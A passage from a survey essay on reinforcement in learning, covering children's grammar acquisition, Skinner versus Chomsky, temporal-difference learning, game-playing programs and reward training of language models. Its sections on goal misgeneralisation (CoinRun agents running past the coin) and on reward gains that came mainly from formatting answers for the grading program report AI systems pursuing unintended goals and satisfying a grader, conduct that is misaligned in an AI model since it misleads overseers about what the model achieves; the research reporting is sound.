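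Other results from the test are hard to explain by either a general rule or simple similarity. About nine in ten children could give the plural of "glass", but only about a third gave "tasses" for the invented word "tass". A child who followed a general rule, or who generalised from the sound of "glass", should have managed both. The children may have thought "tass" already sounded plural.

Children also say "goed" and "mouses", which adults hardly ever say. In 1992, Gary Marcus and colleagues counted 11,521 irregular past-tense forms in the speech of 83 children and found a median rate of about 2.5 per cent for mistakes like "goed". Reinforcement can explain why children make these mistakes, since adults respond well to "walked" and "played" and children could extend the "-ed" ending to "go". It has more difficulty explaining why children stop making them. "I goed outside" is clear and may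 well be true, so parents who judge by truth should approve of it as readily as "I went outside".

Children could give up "goed" without being corrected. MacWhinney lists competition between forms as one of several alternatives to inborn grammatical constraints. A child who keeps hearing "went" where she might have said "goed" gradually comes to prefer "went", even if nobody rewards her or notices her mistake.

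Ramscar et al. (2013) proposed a more exact version, based on the Rescorla–Wagner rule. If a child sees some mice and expects to hear "mouses", her expectation fails when somebody says "mice", even if she has not spoken. The model predicted that thinking about regular plurals such as "rats" would make younger children say "mouses" more often but older children less often. Exposure first strengthens the habit of adding "-s", but later it helps children learn that the habit does not apply to mice. In the experiment, four-year-olds said "mouses" more often and six-year-olds less often, as predicted. The result supports the idea that children learn from failed expectations, since neither praise nor correction of "mouses" caused the change.

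### Smiling at babies

Reinforcement is more plausible as an explanation of how babies babble. Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West took the idea for a 2003 experiment on babies from the brown-headed cowbird. Female cowbirds flick a wing when they hear a song they like, and songs that have drawn this response are especially attractive to other females. Goldstein and colleagues wanted to know whether a mother's reactions could similarly influence her baby's sounds.

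In one experiment, researchers asked mothers of eight-month-olds to smile and move closer without speaking. Half the mothers did this just after their baby made a sound. The others did it at times unrelated to their own baby's sounds. After ten minutes, babies in the first group were making more sounds, and more speech-like ones, than babies in the second. Both groups received similar attention, so the timing must have made the difference. The mothers were silent, so the babies could not have been copying their sounds.

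This is good evidence that social reinforcement affects early speech. It is less clear that reinforcement shaped the quality of the sounds, because the mothers were responding to babbling in general, not only to the better sounds. The babies may have made more advanced sounds because they were excited or were trying to keep their mothers' attention. In either case, the experiment concerns sounds that have no grammar.

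In *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?*, Christopher Sturdy and Elena Nicoladis argue that psychologists should rule out conditioning before proposing special mechanisms for language. They give the example of babies learning to raise their arms because parents respond by smiling or picking them up. They also suggest that social reinforcement could explain how children learn to form questions, but they offer no direct evidence, and Brown and Hanlon's results make this explanation much less likely than the pair's account of gestures.

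### Predicting a word and getting a reward

A base model learns to predict text that people have already written. Suppose it reads "The boys who lost the hat" and gives "are" a probability of 0.5 as the next word, "is" 0.3 and "were" 0.2. Each probability depends on a score for that word. If the next word is "are", the training procedure aims to change the score *z* of each word *i* by

Δ*z*ᵢ = *α*(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)

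where *α* is the learning rate, *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the word, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for every other word. With *α* at 0.1, the score for "are" rises by 0.05, while "is" falls by 0.03 and "were" by 0.02. The procedure makes this change by adjusting numbers inside the network that also affect other sentences, which is how one example can influence what the model does with another.

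To learn by reward, the model would have to choose a word itself. In a simple version, the change would be

Δ*z*ᵢ = *αR*(*e*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)

where *R* is the reward and *e*ᵢ is 1 for the word the model chose and 0 for the others. Suppose "are" earns a reward of 1 and any other word earns 0. If the model says "is", nothing changes, and it does not find out that "are" was right. Averaged over many attempts, the change equals the change from prediction multiplied by the probability that the model says "are". Here it learns half as fast. If it gave "are" a probability of only one in a thousand, it would learn a thousand times more slowly.

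The two methods may therefore push the model in the same direction, but reward can strengthen only words the model already produces, whereas a written text can teach it a word it would almost never have produced. More elaborate reward methods would also make "is" less likely after a failure, but they would still not show the model the right word. A child listening to adults is much like a model trained on text, because she hears the correct word whether or not she would have said it.

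Rothschild argues that next-word prediction is more like Pavlov's conditioning than Skinner's, because a learner in Pavlov's conditioning also comes to predict what follows. He classes prediction as supervised learning, in which each example comes with the right answer. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that supervised learning does not happen in nature, where animals such as squirrels get no schooling. Rothschild replies that the brain may constantly predict what it will see and hear, in which case what it sees or hears next supplies the right answer. This is plausible for speech, but he only suggests it, and he acknowledges that artificial networks use learning methods with no known biological equivalent.

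### Do language models vindicate Skinner?

Some writers think these models settle the old argument in Skinner's favour. *Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner's Approach to Language?* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, claims that the models show that experience is enough to learn a language, and that reinforcement plays a crucial part in this learning. The two claims need different evidence, because someone could learn a language entirely from experience without anyone reinforcing what they say.

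The evidence for the second claim is weak. Developers do use rewards to make chatbots more helpful in conversation, but only after the model has learned to write grammatical prose by prediction. During that earlier training, the model makes the same adjustment whichever word it would have chosen, and it doesn't have to act first. A defender of Skinner could still call each correct prediction a reinforcement, but "reinforcement" would then mean little more than "learning from experience", the sort of loose usage Chomsky complained about in 1959.

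The Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner supported Chomsky in the 1970s, but Gardner (2026) says that AI has made him more sympathetic to Skinner because it learns from huge numbers of examples without any inborn preparation. In a reply printed with Gardner's essay, Pinker grants that Skinner's theory of learning by association had some merit. He denies that language models are stimulus–response machines, because they do a great deal of internal processing between receiving text and producing a word. Rothschild similarly holds that training by association can produce a system whose processing is not associative. The models therefore support Skinner's general view that learning is gradual more than his refusal to explain behaviour by what happens inside the learner.

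### Do they refute Chomsky?

The evidence for learning without inborn grammar is considerably better. The textbook argument for inborn grammar concerns how children learn to form questions. A child who hears "The boy will win" and "Will the boy win?" might conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front. That rule would turn "The boy who can swim will win" into "Can the boy who swim will win?" To form the correct question, the child has to move "will", which means recognising that "who can swim" is part of the subject. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* describes the claim that children know such things without having heard enough evidence to learn them.

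Large models can form such questions, although nobody programs a grammar into them. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi (2024) argues that their success undermines virtually every strong claim that language is innate. He also regards the models as real theories of language, since they develop ways of representing grammar and meaning. The models can predict human judgements quite precisely. In *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, Ambridge and Blything (2024) found a correlation of about 0.9 between a model's predictions and people's ratings of sentences such as "Someone laughed the man".

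This refutes the argument that no general learner could acquire such knowledge from examples, but not the claim that children have some inborn help. *The limitations of large language models for understanding human language and cognition* (2023) objects that models and people may produce similar sentences in quite different ways. Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, emphasise that children need several orders of magnitude less language than models do. Pinker puts a large model's input at about ten trillion words. A child may hear about 100 million by early adolescence, or one word for every 100,000 the model is trained on.

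Chomsky and others also say that the models would learn "impossible" languages, which no human could learn, just as easily as real ones, and so cannot explain why human languages take the forms they do. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on altered versions of English. In some versions they shuffled the words, and in another they put a verb's ending a fixed number of words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, so the strongest form of the claim is false. In 2025 Xiulin Yang and colleagues extended the test to other languages. Their models usually learned a real language more easily than its altered versions, but the results did not cleanly separate all real languages from all impossible ones.

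### Learning from as much language as a child

Gardner suggests that children need fewer examples because adults speak to them simply and in helpful contexts. Pinker doubts this, and says that a model trained on only as much of this speech as a child hears would come nowhere near being smart. Since 2023, researchers have held a yearly competition, the BabyLM Challenge, to train models on no more than 100 million words. The best entries do well on tests of whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. These models therefore learn much of their grammar without trillions of words, though they still learn far less about the world than large models do. The entries also have advantages over children, since they can go through the same text repeatedly and much of it comes from books and other written sources.

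Models do less well when researchers train them only on speech addressed to children. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network on such speech and tested them on questions like the one about the swimming boy. The networks' answers fit the wrong rule, which moves the first auxiliary, better than the right one. In 2025 Francesca Padovani and colleagues reported that models trained on speech to children did not consistently learn grammar better than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text, and often learned it less well. These results count against Gardner's suggestion, although the models were trained only on transcripts, without access to the things the speakers were talking about.

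In 2025 Jonas Mayer Martins and colleagues rewarded a small model of this kind for writing stories that another model scored highly for readability, coherence and creativity. About a million words of this practice improved its storytelling as much as 410 million words of prediction did. The model had already learned to write by prediction, so the experiment is better evidence that reward can improve the use of language than that it can teach language from the start.

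Lennart Stöpler and colleagues tested a reward closer to the one Brown and Hanlon had looked for in family conversations. They rewarded a model when a second model could use its message to answer a question. Ungrammatical messages were somewhat less likely to succeed, so the reward contained some information about grammar. The training changed how the model communicated, but by 2025 it had not improved the model's results on language tests.

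## Reward-learning algorithms as a test of the principles

A program that learns from reward is a cleaner test of Skinner's sufficiency claim than a child is. Its designers have a complete record of its rewards, know what it could do at the start, and can remove a component to see how well it learns without it. Several such programs have found solutions that nobody taught them, but always with help from something besides reward.

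### From Turing's child machine to credit assignment

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested that engineers should build a simple machine, like a child's mind, and teach it, rather than try to imitate an adult's mind directly. Events that led up to a reward signal would become more likely to recur, and events that led up to a punishment signal would become less likely to. Turing had taught such a machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

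Turing thought rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching because they carry so little information. Picking out one letter from 26 takes about 4.7 yes-or-no answers on average, so a pupil guessing a poem of 1,000 letters would need about 4,700 answers if every letter were equally likely. Knowing English would greatly reduce that number, since the earlier words make many of the later letters easy to guess. Turing concluded that the teacher also needs an "unemotional" channel, such as a language for giving orders.

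Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes a machine that Donald Michie devised in the early 1960s to play noughts and crosses. It had a matchbox for each position, containing beads whose colours stood for the possible moves. Michie drew a bead at random to choose each move, and after the game he added beads to the boxes he had used or removed some, depending on the result. What happened at one position had no effect on any other box, so the machine had no stimulus generalisation. The method also rewarded the bad moves in a winning game along with the good ones.

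Marvin Minsky called this last difficulty the credit-assignment problem. A learner must divide the credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it. Sutton and Barto say that all the methods in their book are, in a sense, attempts to solve this problem. Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) treated learning as only one of five main problems, alongside search, pattern recognition, planning and induction.

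### Passing value back along a chain

One solution came partly from the idea of conditioned reinforcers in animal psychology. Arthur Samuel used a version of this solution in a draughts program in 1959, apparently without animals in mind. Sutton and Barto developed it from theories of animal learning in the late 1970s and the 1980s.

Temporal-difference learning gives each situation *s* a value *V*(*s*), which is a forecast of the reward still to come. When *s* leads to a new situation *s′* and a reward *r*, which may be zero, the value of *s* changes by

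Δ*V*(*s*) = *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)]

where *α* is the learning rate and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The bracket is the prediction error. If *γ* is 0, this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule for a single cue.

Suppose that a light, A, comes before a tone, B, and that food worth 1 follows the tone. With *α* at 0.5, *γ* at 1 and all values starting from zero, the first three runs give:

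| Run | Value of A afterwards | Value of B afterwards | Error when B follows A | Error when food arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The light gains no value on the first run because the tone has none yet. On the second run the tone has value, so the light gains some too, although food never follows the light directly. The tone has become a conditioned reinforcer, like the sound of Skinner's food tray, and we can use the rule to calculate how much reinforcement it provides. Lind's simulated ravens learned to value stones in the same way.

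The rule also describes what happens when the food stops. On a fourth run, this time without food, the tone's value falls from 0.875 to about 0.44. The light's value still rises, to about 0.69, and starts to fall only on the next run, because the tone had not yet lost its value when it followed the light on the fourth. Sutton and Barto report the same rise and fall in simulations and in animals that learn about a new cue from an old one without any further reward.

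Temporal-difference learning also predicts, surprisingly, that blocking fails if the new cue starts earlier than the one the animal already knows. The animal should learn about the new cue, and the old one should lose strength. Nobody had observed this when the model appeared, but E. James Kehoe and colleagues confirmed it in 1987 with rabbits that learned to close an inner eyelid.

This is strong evidence for the rule as an account of simple conditioning, although Sutton and Barto call their model "far from being a perfect model". Its predictions about the timing of a response depend heavily on how the theorist represents a stimulus from moment to moment. That representation does not come from reinforcement, and neither does Shepard's psychological space.

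### A prediction error in the brain

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that some brain cells signal this prediction error. The cells release dopamine, a chemical that carries messages between neurons, and Schultz had recorded their activity in monkeys. They fired in a burst when a monkey unexpectedly got a drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, they fired at the cue and no longer at the juice. If the juice did not come after the cue, their firing dropped below its normal rate at about the time the juice was due.

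The errors in the table behave similarly. The error at the food shrinks as the tone comes to predict the food, and the error at the tone eventually shrinks too. The only error left is at the arrival of the light, which nothing predicts. Leaving out the food produces a negative error.

The recordings alone could not show that dopamine causes learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine cells just as the rats received a reward they already expected. The rats then learned about a new cue that they would otherwise have mostly ignored because of blocking. The activation apparently replaced the error signal that a surprising reward would have produced.

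Since 2022 several groups have challenged the standard account. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues found that mice's dopamine response to unpredictable sips of sugar water grew with experience, whereas a simple prediction error should have been largest at the start. They proposed that animals work backwards from a reward to find what tends to come before it. Luke Coddington and colleagues concluded in 2023 that dopamine controls how fast mice learn rather than carrying the error. In 2025 Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported that dopamine in one part of the mouse brain reflects how unexpected an action is, whether or not it earns a reward. Such a signal could strengthen an action through repetition alone.

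Supporters of the prediction-error account have answered some of this. Qian and colleagues reported in 2025 that when they gave mice extra rewards without the usual cue, temporal-difference learning explained both the dopamine signals and the licking better than Jeong's theory did, but only with a suitable representation of the time between trials. Dennis Burke and colleagues reported in 2026 that mice whose rewards came ten times further apart needed only about a tenth as many of them to learn. This is a further difficulty for the prediction-error account, because with a fixed learning rate the number of pairings should matter much more than the time between them.

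Dopamine cells clearly signal something close to a prediction error in many experiments. It is less certain that temporal-difference learning is the right theory of that signal, partly because theorists can often make it fit conflicting results by changing the representation or the learning rate.

### Learning with and without a model

The values in the table predict the amount of reward but not what will happen next. An algorithm that relies only on such values is model-free. A model-based algorithm also learns, or receives from its designers, a description of what each action leads to, and uses it to work out what to do.

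Outcome devaluation distinguishes model-free from model-based learners. Devaluing the food away from the lever leaves a model-free learner's stored value for pressing unchanged, so it should keep pressing at first. A model-based learner expects pressing to produce a pellet and uses the pellet's current value, so it should press less immediately. Adams and Dickinson's moderately trained rats behaved like the model-based learner, while Adams's heavily trained rats behaved like the model-free one.

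Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain uses both methods and relies on whichever is more certain. This would explain why long practice sometimes produces habits, since stored values become more reliable with experience. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) likewise pairs model-free learning with habits and model-based learning with goal-directed behaviour.

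In 2011, Daw and colleagues found signs of both model-free and model-based learning in people. Participants chose between two options, each of which usually led to its own second choice but occasionally to the other's. If an option leads to the unusual second choice and this is rewarded, a model-free learner will repeat that option. A model-based learner will switch to the other option, because it is more likely to lead back to the second choice that was rewarded. People's choices showed a mixture of the two patterns.

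The distinction also helps explain latent learning. In a maze without food, every prediction error in the simple rule is zero, so a model-free learner learns nothing. Once food appears, value moves back only one place per run, so in a maze with 14 choices it would reach the first on the 14th run. Tolman and Honzik's rats more than halved their errors after a single meal. This speed does not rule out model-free learning, because a later version of the rule keeps a fading record of recent places and can update them all after one reward. But a rat that had already learned where each path led could have used that knowledge immediately.

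Behaviour that looks like planning is weak evidence that a learner has a model of how its environment will respond. Sutton and Barto describe a simple noughts and crosses program that learns to set traps several moves ahead for a short-sighted opponent. The program has no model of its opponent and does not search through sequences of moves.

Model-based learning fits more of the animal evidence, but it departs from Skinner's principles. A learner can correct its model by comparing what it expected with what happened, even if no reward follows. Predicting its behaviour therefore requires knowing what it has observed as well as which of its acts brought reward.

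### New moves in games

Michie's method of using one matchbox per position would not work for backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ positions. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, first described in 1992, used a neural network to estimate the value of a position, so each game also changed its estimates for positions similar to those it had played. It learned by temporal differences while playing against itself. An early version with no expert advice about strategy became about as good as the best earlier programs. After Tesauro added features that experts considered important and a short search through possible replies, the program reached the level of the world's best players.

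TD-Gammon also changed how people play. With certain opening rolls, experts used to expose a piece to claim a useful point. The program chose a safer move, which tournament players came to adopt. It was never rewarded for that move in particular, since the reward came only at the end of a game. The dice probably helped it learn, because they led it into positions it would not have chosen.

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished professional commentators. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would have chosen it about one time in ten thousand. Before playing against itself, AlphaGo had learned to predict expert moves from some 30 million positions in human games. It also searched possible continuations before each move.

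AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, used no human games. It was given the rules, which provided a perfect model of how each move would change the board. It searched ahead, then trained its network to favour the same moves as the search and to predict the winner. Learning from the search resembles having a teacher who supplies the answers, and only the prediction of the winner came directly from reward. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, the full program scored 5,185 and its network without search scored 3,055, a gap so large that the weaker player would almost never win.

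Self-play also partly filled the role of a trainer in shaping, because the opponent improved along with the learner and kept the games difficult but winnable. Dupoux and colleagues credit learning from action with finding "truly novel solutions via search", and these programs fit that description better than the idea that reward alone produced the new moves.

Reward-learning algorithms also show that a complete reinforcement history may do little to help an observer predict behaviour. DeepMind could record every game AlphaGo Zero played against itself, but the practical way to find out what it would do in a new position was to run it. Turing had expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

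KataGo, a Go program that uses similar methods, played ordinary Go better than any human, but its training had left it with a weakness that a human could exploit. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues reported that they had trained a program to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of their games, often by luring KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. A strong amateur among the researchers learned to win the same way.

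### The coin at the end of the level

KataGo's play was still directed at winning, but the program's goal was less clear in an experiment that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. They trained agents, or programs that act, on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The agents were rewarded only for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level.

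The researchers then moved the coin. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Every reward in training had been consistent with both "get the coin" and "go to the far right". Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation, in which a learner keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend.

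The same ambiguity arose with the pigeon rewarded for pecking a green light, and the remedy is also familiar from animal experiments. When the researchers put the coin in random places in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents ignored it much less often. A small part of the reinforcement history can therefore make a large difference if it separates two goals that are otherwise rewarded together, but designers have to know which goals to separate.

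Later studies found similar failures. In 2022 Rohin Shah and colleagues described an agent that had earned rewards by following an expert partner around a set of coloured spheres. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost points. Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023) examined a network that had learned to find cheese in the top right-hand part of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for it and sometimes for the corner, depending on the layout. It seems to have learned several competing goals, so it may be a mistake to ask which one it "really" had.

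Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported in 2025 that agents learned the intended goal more often if training concentrated on levels where their scores fell furthest below the best possible. This helped even when levels that distinguished the intended goal from other goals were rare. But the tests used simple grid worlds, and the method did not always work.

### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward could explain intelligence and the abilities that go with it. To find enough nuts, a squirrel needs to see, climb and remember where it buried them. A sufficiently powerful learner in a rich environment might therefore acquire perception, memory, social skills and even language in pursuit of a single reward.

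The thesis of Silver and colleagues resembles Skinner's sufficiency claim but leaves much more to the learner. Skinner proposed particular laws of conditioning, whereas Silver and colleagues left open how their learner would work and gave no guarantee of how much experience it would need. Supporters can therefore blame any failure on a weak learner or a poor environment, which makes the thesis very hard to test.

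Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued in 2022 that a single-number reward is a poor way to represent conflicting aims, especially if their relative importance changes. David Abel and colleagues showed in 2021 that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the present situation and action. Suppose a driver must keep left at both of two junctions or right at both. If both permitted policies earn the greatest possible reward, left and right must each be a best choice at each junction, so switching sides must earn just as much. Designers can avoid the problem by including the driver's earlier choice in the description of the situation, but the reward itself does not specify this change.

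Other objections concern how long learning takes. Rawat calls reinforcement learning "a drastic simplification of biological learning", because algorithms that start without knowledge of a task may need millions of attempts to find what animals learn quickly. Animals start with inherited knowledge. Silver and colleagues could reply that natural selection works rather like reward, but then much of the explanation would lie in the species' history rather than the individual's, as it does in Shepard's theory.

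Dupoux and colleagues add that learning from action works poorly when there are many possible actions, and that it needs a well-specified reward, which is rare outside artificial tasks. They think learning from observation can help. In one of their examples, a program first learned compact descriptions of images by comparing them. An agent that used these descriptions then learned from reward to play Atari video games as well as one given hand-written descriptions of the game's state.

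There is less agreement about whether the field is a form of behaviourism. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, call reinforcement learning "a behaviourist learning system" in its formal structure. They argue that it inherited behaviourism's neglect of how a learner organises knowledge, and therefore has difficulty with new combinations of familiar parts. This criticism fits Michie's matchboxes well but AlphaGo Zero less well, because that program combined a learned network with a model of the game and a search.

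Sutton and Barto place their field closer to Thorndike than to Skinner. Their algorithms, like the learning described by Thorndike's law of effect, try actions, select among them by their consequences and link the successful ones to particular situations. Sutton and Barto note that Skinner disliked the idea of such links and emphasised selection alone. They also deny that reinforcement learning requires a blank slate. They say the set of actions a designer makes available is like the instinctive clawing and biting of Thorndike's cats, which narrowed the search for a way out of the box. They admit that the use of their principles to model experiments like Skinner's, with rewards on different schedules, "is not well developed".

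*On Models, Behaviorism and the Neural Basis of Learning* (1991) concluded that Skinner was probably right to want behaviour understood in its own right before relating it to the brain, but wrong to limit the science to descriptive laws. The history of temporal-difference learning supports both judgements. Sutton and Barto based it on behavioural experiments, and neuroscientists later used it to interpret recordings from dopamine cells. But it explains behaviour by the learner's internal predictions, the kind of explanation Skinner wanted psychology to avoid.

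## Does reward training give language models new solutions?

A base model learns from text that includes many worked solutions to mathematical problems. If it solves more problems after reward training, it may have learned something new, or the rewards may only have made it more likely to produce solutions it could already write. This doubt did not arise with AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games. Since 2025 researchers have tried to distinguish between the two possibilities, mostly using tasks where a computer can check the answer.

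### One training step

Most of the experiments use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or a close variant. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each a reward *r*, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure then compares each answer with the rest of its group by calculating

*A* = (*r* − *μ*)/*σ*

where *μ* is the group's average reward and *σ* is the standard deviation of its rewards. If *A* is positive, the procedure makes every token in the answer more probable (a token is the word or piece of a word that a model chooses at each step). If *A* is negative, it makes them less probable.

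Suppose the model writes four answers and one is right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so *A* is 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Like Michie's matchboxes, GRPO rewards the useless steps in a successful answer along with the useful ones. It also cannot reward an answer the model never writes. A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem will get all four answers wrong about 92 per cent of the time. New behaviour is still possible, as shaping shows.

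### The base model catches up

If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over a set of problems. A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 73 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. A model that fails a problem on one attempt may therefore be likely to solve it when given many.

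Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare base models with their reward-trained versions. The reward-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every set of problems as the number of attempts grew. In one case the base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts.

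A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems. Reward training raises that chance to 80 per cent on six of them and lowers it to zero on the other four. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5 to 48 per cent. With 128 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve all ten, and the reward-trained model will solve only six.

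A model can also reach the right number by luck despite bad reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. They found at least one sound solution to 24 of the base model's 25 problems and to 23 of the reward-trained model's 25. Luck is even less likely to explain their results on programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

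They concluded that reward training made models better at finding solutions already available to them but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training a model on answers written by a stronger model widened that range, as expected from the earlier comparison of reward with prediction.

### Changing a few words

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how reward training changed a small model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a single autoencoder on activity from before, during and after reward training, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout.

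Only about ten features changed much. The strengthened ones mostly concerned layout, such as the start of a new step or the marks around a formula. Du and colleagues added these features to the activity of the original model, which had received no rewards. This raised its rate of correct answers in the required format from 5 to 19 per cent, about the same as the reward-trained model's. Accuracy changed much less when they counted correct answers in any format. Most of the early improvement therefore came from putting answers where the grading program could find them. After 2,000 further training steps, accuracy in any format rose from 30 to 41 per cent, so longer training improved the reasoning somewhat.

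Du and colleagues found 29 school mathematics problems that another model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards, where "wrong" meant only that its single most probable answer was incorrect. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, which is clear evidence that reward training did not make these problems solvable for the first time. But a random attempt by the original model already succeeded 23.5 per cent of the time on average, so the result is weak evidence about harder problems.

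In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. Reward training had raised a model's success rate on these problems from 10 to 19.3 per cent. They had the base model write the answers, but wherever the two models differed on the most likely next token, they used the reward-trained model's token. This changed only about 4 per cent of tokens but raised the success rate to 18.4 per cent, which was about nine-tenths of the full gain.

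Every one of these mixed answers began with "Alright". Making the base model start with that word, with no other help, raised its success rate to 13.2 per cent. The later choices contributed more. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules instead did not have the same benefit, and using the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement gave a success rate of only 14.7 per cent.

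The base model wrote 96 per cent of each mixed answer, so it could already carry out most of the steps. In Staddon and Simmelhag's terms, reward had mainly selected among behaviours the model could already produce. But it had done more than make the base model's most probable answers more frequent. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tested a sampling method that favours whole answers that the base model gives a high probability, and it brought no consistent gain on these problems. A few different choices early in an answer can lead to a solution that the base model would seldom have reached alone.

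Over 256 attempts, the mixed answers also solved more of the problems than the reward-trained model's answers did, 67.5 per cent against 61.4 per cent. This supports the suggestion by Yue and colleagues that reward training makes a model's answers less varied.

### Solutions that were almost out of reach

Most of the evidence on the other side comes from invented tasks, which let researchers control what a model has learned before reward training. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model on a code in which a letter can stand for a string of other letters. For example, *c* might stand for *ae*, and *a* for *bc*. The model first learned to predict random sequences of single replacements, each swapping a letter for its string or a string for its letter. In reward training, it received a long string and earned a reward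 if it reduced the string to the right letter.

The model could write only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one replacement at a time. It needed shortcuts, such as turning *bae* into *a* without first writing *bc*, and its earlier training had contained none.

Before reward training, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels with 1,024 attempts per problem. That is about 33,000 failures, so its average chance per attempt was probably below one in 10,000. After reward training it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts, although it had never practised on any that hard.

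Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules of the code, so they could check every step. At first the model only became more reliable at single replacements. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training steps and became more common than single replacements after about 12,500. By the end, the model was mostly reusing shortcuts it had found earlier, which suggests it had built up a stock of methods rather than getting lucky each time.

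They also trained a copy of the model to imitate its own successful answers and ignore its failures. This copy improved faster at first but then stalled. The reward did not depend on whether each step was valid, so some successful answers contained mistakes, and the copy learned those too. GRPO also uses the failures. It tends to make a kind of step more common if

*k*⁺/*n* − *k*⁻/(*G* − *n*)

is positive and less common if it is negative. Here *G* is the number of answers in the group, *n* is the number that succeeded, and *k*⁺ and *k*⁻ are the numbers of successful and failed answers containing the step. Suppose two of four answers succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and both failures. The result is 0.5 − 1, or −0.5, so GRPO discourages a step that imitation would have copied.

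The same method worked with a larger, ordinary language model that had to simplify logical circuits. The model first learned from examples to remove one part at a time, then learned from reward to remove several at once. At four increasing levels of difficulty, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. Before reward training, it had rarely solved any of these, even in 1,024 attempts.

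These shortcuts carried over to some new cases but not others. Reward training had required two shortcuts that each remove an expression whose value never changes. The model correctly used a third shortcut of this kind in 7 of the 9 circuits where it applied, although no training problem had required it. It used a different kind of shortcut, which simplifies "(*X* and *Y*) or *X*" to *X*, in none of 11 circuits. This pattern is a little like a generalisation gradient, except that similarity here depends on logical structure.

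The results are good evidence that reward can teach a model a procedure it almost never used before training. But the hard problems were hard mainly because of the length limit. With a longer limit, the starting model might have solved many of them one step at a time, so the trained model's new ability was to take several familiar steps at once.

### Combining two skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model 25 rules for changing strings of letters. One rule, for example, removes repeated letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". The model learned each rule separately under a meaningless name such as func_16. It then earned rewards for applying two rules in succession. The researchers tested it on rules it had not combined during reward training.

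The model's accuracy rose from about 5 to 30 per cent on problems with three rules and from 1 to 15 per cent on those with four, although it had never been rewarded on problems with more than two. Rewards for single rules had almost no effect on these longer problems. Training it to imitate correct two-rule answers didn't help much either, and accuracy with three rules never exceeded 2.6 per cent.

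Yuan and colleagues argued that the work on pass@k had missed such gains because it used problems that base models could already solve. On their own easy problems, the advantage of reward training also shrank with more attempts. On problems with five rules, the advantage grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

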